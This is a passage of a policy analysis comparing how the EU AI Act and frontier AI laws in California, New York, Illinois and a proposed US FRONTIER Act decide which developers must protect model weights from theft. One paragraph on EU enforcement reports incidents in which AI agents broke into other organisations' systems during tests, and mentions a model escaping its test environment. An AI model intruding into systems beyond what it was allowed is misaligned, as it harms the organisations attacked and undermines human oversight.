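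The exemption is hard to apply because one model can beat another at programming and lose to it at biology. A developer that compares only average scores might exempt a model with one unusually dangerous skill. A careful reading would require the published model to be better at every dangerous task. Under the exemption, the strength of the best open-weight model also determines how many developers must guard anything. A later section covers the Act's other special treatment of published weights.

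According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Article 55 still binds Meta, so the company must show adequate protection in some other way, without an agreed list of attackers to measure that protection against.

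### Firms that modify another company's model

The European Commission counts a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Its rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. By contrast, the Senate bill of 2024 would have treated any company that fine-tuned a covered model as its developer.

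If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that adds less than a third of that, 2 × 10^25, has no provider duties. Original developers often don't publish their totals. If the company cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the general threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that threshold is 10^25, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24.

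| Extra training by the second company | It knows the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP | It does not know and cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered |

The company in the middle row is covered only because the original developer kept the model's training compute secret. For any model above 10^25 FLOP, the fallback figure is lower than a third of the actual training compute, so this secrecy always lowers the threshold for the company modifying the model. A covered company must notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk.

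The Commission chose a relative test because further training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. The test treats large and small models alike, but it is very lenient for the largest. If the original model took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company modifying it could add almost 2 × 10^26 without meeting the test, which is enough to exceed the American threshold for a new model. Casper and colleagues also warn that modest further training can substantially change a capable model's abilities, which is another argument against a relative test. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the test and that it may change its approach.

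The risk of theft depends less on how much extra training a company does than on who holds a copy of the weights. If a company customises a model through the developer's online service, the weights stay with the developer. If the developer sends the company the weights, there is a second copy to steal, and a company that adds only a little training has no duty as a provider to guard it, though the developer could require protection by contract. A security mandate written to prevent theft would cover anyone who holds the unpublished weights of a covered model, whether or not they have altered them.

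### How many models pass 10^25 FLOP

In late 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* attributed the models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies". The number of models has grown quickly, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In its median forecast, the number above 10^26 roughly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030. If the count above 10^25 has grown at the same pace, it would have reached about 80 by the end of 2026. This extrapolation includes models not offered in the EU.

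Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Act does not require it to list models that have been exempted after a rebuttal, so a developer could rebut the presumption without the public learning of it. News and legal commentary on the first months of enforcement report no designations and no successful rebuttals. Rebuttal and designation, the discretionary parts of the system, therefore have no public track record, and outsiders can judge only the effects of the 10^25 presumption.

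### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. SB 1047 and the Senate bill would have left more of this power with legislators. Article 51 says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reads as a statutory duty. The consolidated text of July 2026 still contains the original figure.

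It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Training runs have grown, so 10^25 now catches models well behind the leaders, and the threshold should rise if it is meant to identify the most advanced models. But algorithms have also become more efficient, which is a reason to lower it if it is meant to identify dangerous models. The Act's wording favours the first aim. A security mandate would have more reason to keep the threshold low until tests show that models near it would be of no use to a thief.

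The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has set up a pool of experts to advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class and has commissioned outside studies of possible criteria. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines how widely a model is used, a criterion already in Annex XIII. Reach makes sense as a criterion for the Act, which also covers manipulation and harm to fundamental rights, but a legislature that borrowed the EU's classification for a law about theft would do better to leave it out. Benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, which the Commission says it may add to its classification tests, would be more useful for security.

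### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Inadequate security can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

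The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how the companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions also covered the physical protection of the models' infrastructure.

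The requests had limited force. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that a company that ignores a first request risks a fine for not responding only after a second one. When Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported on the requests, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

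The requests followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The incidents raised a dispute about when the Act applies, which also matters for model theft. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and specialists doubted that it covered the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. A Commission official said it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

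The guidelines partly support broad coverage. They count a model's lifecycle from the main pre-training run, and the systemic-risk duties apply throughout it. They also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells. But a model kept purely for research could still fall outside the Act, even though its weights might be the most valuable the company has. A security mandate could close this gap by applying whenever a company possesses the weights, whether or not it sells the model.

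The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These could make rebuttal more reliable, because officials could check a developer's claim that its model is unexceptional.

### Whether discretion makes coverage unpredictable

A low threshold combined with case-by-case discretion is attractive for security because it catches efficient models that a limit of 10^26 would miss and leaves room for error in developers' own figures. Rebuttal can remove developers who pose little risk, and designation can add dangerous ones below the threshold. Because the Commission can make both corrections, the threshold need not be exact.

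The objection is that developers cannot plan around case-by-case decisions. A company below 10^25 FLOP can check its compute but cannot tell how the Commission would weigh seven criteria. A company just above must guess whether its model will rank among the "most advanced" when it notifies the Commission. This uncertainty is a problem when the duty is to build defences, which can take a year or more, because a designated developer has duties from the day it learns of the decision.

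The procedure addresses some of this. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and hear its reply, and it must give reasons. A legislature could go further by giving newly designated developers a short period to build full defences, while requiring basic measures such as restricted access to the weights at once. It could also publish the test scores that would normally lead to designation. Developers could then test their own models to see roughly where they stood, though publishing exact scores would encourage companies to train models that score just below them.

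Politics may limit discretion more than procedure does. When the Commission fined Google under a different digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies, Soares reports. Washington could contest a decision to designate an American company's model as a deliberate choice, whereas a fixed compute threshold applies to every company. The Commission can also exercise discretion quietly by choosing whom to investigate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, urged it to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and the first security requests went only to selected developers. That keeps enforcement manageable, but the law could cover a little-known company with a dangerous model for years before anyone asked how it guards the weights.

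## California, New York and Illinois: a compute threshold combined with a revenue test

The EU lets officials add and release developers case by case. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law since SB 1047 failed, and these laws instead combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. Among developers above the threshold, only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to describe how they protect their model weights.

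### California's two-step definition

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general-purpose output and many possible uses, so the law excludes specialised protein models, as the EU's does. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material change the developer makes. For example, a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning qualifies, because the total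 is 1.1 × 10^26.

The developer must have used that much computing power itself, or intend to. Under this wording, unlike under the 2024 Senate bill, a start-up that only adapts a downloaded frontier model is not a frontier developer.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if a group with $10 billion in revenue controls it. If the group owns 30% of the developer but doesn't control it, the group's revenue does not count.

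Because the revenue test is based on the previous year, it can be slow to cover a fast-growing company. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028, even if it had held the weights of a frontier model throughout 2027.

### What each tier must do about weights

A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One of the framework's ten topics is the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This duty does not cover weights the developer has published, and a later section examines the consequences.

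Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework. When they release a model, they must publish a short report with their web address, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. The report does not have to address theft. Only a release triggers the requirement, so a small developer that keeps its model for internal use does not have to publish a report.

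The law doesn't specify how strong a large developer's protections must be. The company chooses its practices and the state can penalise it for departing from them, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping that promise. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The 2024 Senate bill would have allowed up to $1 million per day.

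Developers in both tiers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft itself. The narrower duty is a serious security weakness because a thief could hold the weights for months before anyone was harmed.

### New York's two versions

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). This first version based coverage on what a developer spent on training. An early print of the bill from the New York State Senate defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute at average cloud prices. The signed law applied to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model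 and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to an analysis on JD Supra.

The first version also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, however few operations it took. But the developer still had to meet the $100 million spending test, so a start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would not have been a large developer and would have had no duties. In practice the clause applied mainly to developers that met the spending test and also made smaller models.

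New York had rewritten its law by April 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new revenue test for large frontier developers as identical to California's. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, matches California's law on the 10^26 compute threshold, the rule on fine-tuning and the $500 million revenue threshold, which includes affiliates. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

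The final text omits the distillation clause. It still counts compute for the original run and for later changes, but it does not mention compute used for a separate teacher model. Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trains a flagship model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^25. On a literal reading, the smaller model is not a frontier model, and the company's framework need not cover how its weights are protected, even if it has most of the flagship's dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues' accounting rules would have added the flagship's compute to the smaller model's total and covered both.

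The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), written before the amendment, noted that the revenue test could cover a different group of companies from New York's spending test. Hypothetical cases show how much the two tests' coverage can differ.

| Case | RAISE as first signed | SB 53 and amended RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue spends $300 million on a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Lower tier, no security framework |
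| Company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $80 million | Not covered | Security framework required |
| The same company makes a distilled model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP from a $400 million flagship, for $20 million | Distilled model covered | Distilled model not covered |
| Start-up spends $6 million distilling a rival's flagship | Not covered | Not covered |

For a security mandate, the laboratory with no revenue is the most troubling case, because New York originally covered it and then stopped requiring it to describe its protections. The amendment did add the company in the second row, whose model fell outside the first version of the law only because its compute was cheap.

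New York's law still differs from California's in ways that affect enforcement. Large developers must describe their practices "in detail", developers in both tiers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with this office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which would help outsiders notice when one has not.

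### Illinois and yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it is modelled on California's law, with the same two tiers and $500 million revenue threshold. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's attorney general oversee and enforce it.

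Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's legislators had removed a similar requirement, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53. An early version of New York's bill also required yearly audits, but the amended law does not.

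The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the framework's subjects, so the duty to safeguard weights, described in the first section, probably also starts in 2028.

An auditor can check whether a company does what its framework describes, such as limiting how many employees can copy the weights. This is an improvement over a published framework that no outsider checks. But an audit of compliance does not establish that the measures would stop a government's hackers unless the framework promises that they would. The audit requirement also does not cover a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million.

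### The reasons for a revenue test

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53's compute threshold to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. Legislators had raised the revenue test to $500 million by September, one of several changes the committee's *SB 53* (2025) attributes to opponents' concerns. The bill's official findings likewise describe the aim as following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

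A small company needs roughly as many lawyers and security staff to write a framework as a large one does, so compliance takes up a larger share of its budget. A revenue test is also quick to apply, because a company's accountants have already checked last year's figure and a listed company publishes it.

Combining a revenue test with a compute threshold avoids covering large firms that are only trying out AI. Bommasani and colleagues, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to implement, had objected to size tests for that reason. Under SB 53, a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. New York's law also excludes companies that only use, host or build on others' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

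A large university can take in more than $500 million a year, so a revenue test alone would not exempt it. New York therefore separately exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a publicly backed computing consortium. California's definitions contain no such exemption. Exempting universities makes sense for paperwork but less so for security, because a thief would value a university's frontier model as much as a company's, and universities usually have more open networks.

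The revenue test is defensible for a transparency law because a company with little revenue usually has few customers, so its model's failures reach fewer people. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* counts SB 53's clear, narrow scope among the law's strengths.

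### Why revenue is a poor guide to theft

A test based on last year's revenue can miss models that thieves would want to steal, because a company can train a very capable model before it has sold anything. Investors pay for the first training runs, and some laboratories may postpone products for years to concentrate on research. If such a laboratory trains a model that can help build a biological weapon, the three states treat it more leniently than a company that sells a weaker model to millions of people.

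The ability to pay doesn't justify this difference very well either. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost $159 million in the earlier example. Any company that passes the compute threshold has already found the money for such a run, and the funds it has raised would be a better measure of what it can spend on defences than its sales. The compute threshold already excludes almost every start-up, so the revenue test relieves only those that have spent on the scale of a frontier developer.

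This argument weakens as computing gets cheaper. If rental prices fall at the rate Epoch AI expects computing power per dollar to grow, the same run would cost about $43 million after five years. A small company might then afford the training but not defences against foreign intelligence services. Its model would be just as dangerous if stolen, however little money the company had. A legislature could keep the security duty in place and give such a company public help in meeting it, or let it train on a guarded government cluster.

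A sharp revenue line also encourages avoidance. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports critics' worry about a "regulatory cliff", where firms stay just below 10^26 FLOP or arrange their operations to avoid crossing $500 million. The affiliate rule blocks the simplest method, putting the laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales, and few companies would give up revenue just to avoid publishing a framework. But SL4 defences would cost far more, so a mandate to build them would give a company near the line a much stronger reason to delay sales or move them to a partner it does not control.

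### Whether low-revenue frontier developers exist

Defenders of the revenue test can reply that the gap is mostly theoretical, because training a frontier model costs so much that almost every developer that does it has large revenues. Evidence from 2025 partly supports them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and Brookings says SB 53 applies to only a handful of actors.

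But these estimates do not sort developers by revenue, so they don't show how many fall in the gap. That number will be hard to find in public records, because New York's list will name only large developers and a small frontier developer in California becomes visible only when it releases a model. Laboratories that have trained a frontier model without disclosing it are the hardest to count.

Even if the reply is correct, it does not favour the revenue test for a security mandate, because if few low-revenue companies train frontier models, covering them burdens only a few companies, and if many do, exempting them leaves many models poorly guarded.

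The better defence of the revenue test is that, as more models pass 10^26 operations, some may come from small companies and be well behind the best, so imposing duties on all their developers could be wasteful. However, that waste would come from an outdated compute threshold, and an exemption for low revenue would cover dangerous models as well as ordinary ones.

California's legislators conceded in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting is reasonable for a disclosure law, which can be extended when a new risk appears. It is a poor way to prevent theft, because a later law cannot recover a model that someone has already copied.

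A legislature could apply the revenue test to only some duties. It could require only large companies to publish frameworks and undergo outside audits, but require every frontier developer to protect its weights. The next section covers tests based on research spending, which are meant to cover companies with little revenue but large budgets.

### Keeping the definitions current

Fixed thresholds go out of date, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned while California was preparing its rules. The Reason Foundation says algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, developers would need only an eighth as much compute after four years, so 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could train a model that now takes 10^26. SB 53 also does not adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, so rising prices will slowly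 bring smaller companies into the large tier.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. The law tells it to keep "frontier model" aimed at the frontier and "large frontier developer" aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must take account of:

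- thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

The word "well-resourced" may allow the department to recommend a test based on funds raised or money spent on training, which would cover a laboratory with no revenue. Such a test would be harder to verify than a revenue test, although a private company's revenue is not public either. The listed considerations do not include whether the definition covers the models most worth stealing.

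The department can only recommend changes, which legislators must then pass. An earlier draft of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power in 2025. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. As of early August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no recommendation as filed, about five months before the first was due.

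New York's office must publish a yearly report starting in January 2028, and the report may recommend changes to the law. The office can also make rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements. It probably could not lower the $500 million revenue threshold, because an agency's rules cannot contradict the statute. But its power to add reporting requirements is not expressly limited to large developers, so it might be able to make smaller frontier developers describe how they protect their model weights. Illinois set its revenue threshold by statute, so changing it would ordinarily require new legislation.

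Congress could preempt all three states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Mondaq, it would require outside audits and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, which seems to include guarding unreleased weights. If Congress passed it in that form, a state that wanted to extend its security duties to low-revenue developers might have to wait until the three years ended.

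## The FRONTIER Act and competing proposals: tests based on research spending

A spending test would cover laboratories without sales, which state revenue tests miss, because training frontier models is expensive even for a developer with no customers. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic, an advocacy group and a House bill called the FRONTIER Act proposed spending tests for federal law. The proposals differ on the amount, whether the developer must also have revenue, and who may change the figures later.

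### The argument for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a frontier AI law should identify large developers by their spending and cover everything risky they do. Dean Ball is a policy researcher who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample definition has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

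Their case starts with the weaknesses of training compute as a test. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a question before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet it was almost certainly trained with too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. Models of this kind also do better with more computing time for each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

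Compute has also become harder to count. When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, experts assumed that about 99% of a model's training compute went into the original run. By 2025 industry observers estimated that later training used 10% to 20% of the compute, and they expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what a regulator should do if a model keeps learning after release, or if a covered model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. State legislatures could answer these questions, but their answers might differ, so that a model covered in one state would be exempt in a neighbouring one.

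They also reject dangerous abilities as the trigger, at least for now. Experts disagree about how to measure these abilities, many of which would emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to produce evidence about danger, so they do not want its coverage to depend on already having that evidence.

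Some of the risks they describe bear directly on theft. A foreign government could steal a poorly guarded algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished method for training better models, and use it to build powerful models of its own. A company might hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. Two models that are each fairly harmless could be dangerous together, such as a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. A duty that applies to one model at a time would miss all of these risks, but a duty on the company could require it to vet its staff and protect its secrets.

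The paper compares AI developers with banks. US law bases many of a bank's duties on its size, because financial products change quickly and a failure in the bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation works product by product, since a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later. Model weights resemble bank products because their safety depends on the developer's current networks and employees. A company that dismisses its security team makes every model it holds easier to steal.

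A spending threshold should also need fewer updates, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. They expect legislators without technical training to follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models. They also want the government's few AI experts to concentrate on the frontier companies.

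### Objections to a spending test

A company could divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends enough to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such schemes. Banking rules, for example, treat companies under common control as one, and labour law has a test for businesses that are separate on paper but run as a single enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

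Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that the test would cover too few developers. Dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and the developers of those models might spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. If a manageable number of smaller firms also built dangerous models, a second entity-based law could cover them. If there were too many, governments might consider restricting who may possess powerful models, though this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit that they have no very good answer and recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

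The reply is adequate for a disclosure law but weaker for a security mandate, because a thief would choose the poorly defended small firm. However, a security mandate becomes less useful as dangerous abilities spread. If a hundred firms can each build a dangerous model cheaply, a hostile government can build one too and has little reason to steal one. The gap in coverage does the most harm in between, when perhaps a dozen firms can build such a model and some spend too little to qualify.

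A spending test can also cover firms whose models no one would want to steal, because a company might spend $1 billion and produce a mediocre model. Such a company can at least pay for defences.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan used a test of $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) also reports. By July, Obernolte's next bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), counted both revenue and spending.

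A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in California. Two higher tiers depend on the combined spending of the company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue in 36 months | AI development spending in 36 months |
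|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier. It repeats the calculation on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company can enter a tier mid-year, whereas under the state revenue tests it must wait for a new calendar year. The revenue threshold is also much lower than in the June draft. It is $50 million over 36 months, which averages under $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the earlier figure.

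AI development spending includes everything a company pays to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI. The bill counts these costs regardless of accounting treatment, so a company cannot lower its total by spreading a large purchase over several years. The company must still decide which costs belong to AI development, which is difficult for a data centre that trains models at night and serves customers by day. That decision matters only for a company near a threshold. Because security spending counts, a company slightly below $1 billion moves closer to the large tier when it spends more on protecting its weights.

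The definition may also overlook in-kind contributions. For example, an investor that owns 30% of a laboratory might give it free use of a data centre. The laboratory would spend nothing on the computing, and the investor might not be an affiliate because it does not control the laboratory. A regulator could argue that the laboratory paid in shares, but the bill does not settle the point.

The affiliate rule also has a gap. The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controlling owner with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the simplest form of the evasion that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. The drafters probably did not intend this, and adding the words "directly or" would fix it.

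### Duties at each tier

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions and the results of any risk assessments under the developer's safety framework. The developer must also notify the government of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include unauthorised access to the model's weights, and their modification or theft, even if nobody has yet been harmed. In California, a theft counts only if it causes death or injury.

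Large developers must do more:

- write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks;
- hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it;
- send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months;
- register with the government and disclose their main owners.

Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor that reports at least every six months. The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework is good enough. The June draft would have required licensed auditors for every company above $500 million in revenue. The July bill covers companies with far lower revenue but imposes the most demanding check on fewer companies. A laboratory that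 had spent $12 billion and earned $3 billion would remain in the large tier, so no licensed assessor would have to judge its defences.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. Fines reach $1 million per violation per day. At any tier, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

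### The clause on model weights

A large developer's framework must explain how the company uses cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer." This provision alone resembles California's disclosure duty, but the bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The requirements must address each subject that a framework covers, including the protection of weights. The Under Secretary could therefore specify which attackers large developers must be able to stop, and the yearly auditor would check compliance. This would make the Act a security mandate, though its strength would depend on the Under Secretary's rules.

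For very large developers, the verification organisation assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This test is awkward for theft because a very useful model could pass with weaker defences than a less useful one, even though its usefulness makes it more attractive to thieves.

The clause protects less than Ball and Ramakrishnan would like. Company spending determines which developers have duties, but compute still determines which models they must protect, because the bill defines model weights as numbers in a frontier model. A company that spends $20 billion therefore has no duty to guard a smaller model that it trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even one distilled from its flagship. The clause also omits algorithmic secrets, which a company could lose without losing any weights.

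The Act's duties can also begin too late. A developer must publish a framework within 90 days of becoming large or within a year of the Act's passage, whichever is later. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost $159 million in the earlier example, so a new laboratory could pay for six such runs before its spending reached $1 billion, and it would have no duty to secure any of the resulting models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition reduces this problem by counting planned spending.

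A company can also leave a tier when its old spending stops counting. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion in one year and then nearly stops falls out of the large tier within about three years. It may still hold its model weights, so a security mandate should keep applying to it for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill lets the Under Secretary change the Act's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but only to "increase" them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

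In using this power, the Under Secretary must choose the levels that best cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, considering inflation, changes in training costs, and advances in algorithms and hardware. Inflation and larger training runs are reasons to raise the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, and cheaper training is a reason to lower the spending threshold. The Under Secretary would have to consider the reasons to lower the thresholds but could not act on them.

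If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every 16 months, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train at enactment would take only 1.25 × 10^25 by the second two-year review. Its developer would then fall outside all three tiers and would not even have to report a theft. At either review, the Under Secretary could leave the threshold at 10^26 or raise it, but could not lower it. Raising it would exempt still more capable models.

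Falling costs weaken the spending threshold in the same way. If computing power per dollar also grows 1.3 times a year, matching the capability of a model from a $159 million training run would cost about $7 million after four years, or about 23 times less. A company could train such a model many times without spending close to $1 billion.

The one-way power has a reasonable purpose, since a fixed compute threshold will naturally need to rise as training runs grow. It also lets smaller companies plan without fearing that an agency will extend the law to them, and it leaves Congress to decide whether to cover new firms. For a transparency law, these benefits may be worth the loss of flexibility.

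The consequences are worse for a security mandate. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 and a model below that figure then proved dangerous, the bill would provide no clear way to reverse the change. Repealing the regulation might restore the original number, but a developer could challenge the repeal in court as a decrease that the Act does not allow. A cautious official might therefore never raise the threshold, and the Act would keep covering developers of ordinary models. The bill also lacks a designation power like the European Commission's, which could compensate for a threshold that is too high.

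Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds within limits, for instance to no less than 10^25 FLOP and only after government tests had found dangerous abilities in models below the current threshold. It could also apply the lower thresholds only to the duty to protect weights, so that a smaller company would have to guard a dangerous model without taking on the audits and quarterly summaries.

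States could do little about some of these gaps. According to the sponsors' summary, the Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary doesn't list a direct duty to protect model weights, so a state might still be able to impose one on companies that the federal thresholds miss.

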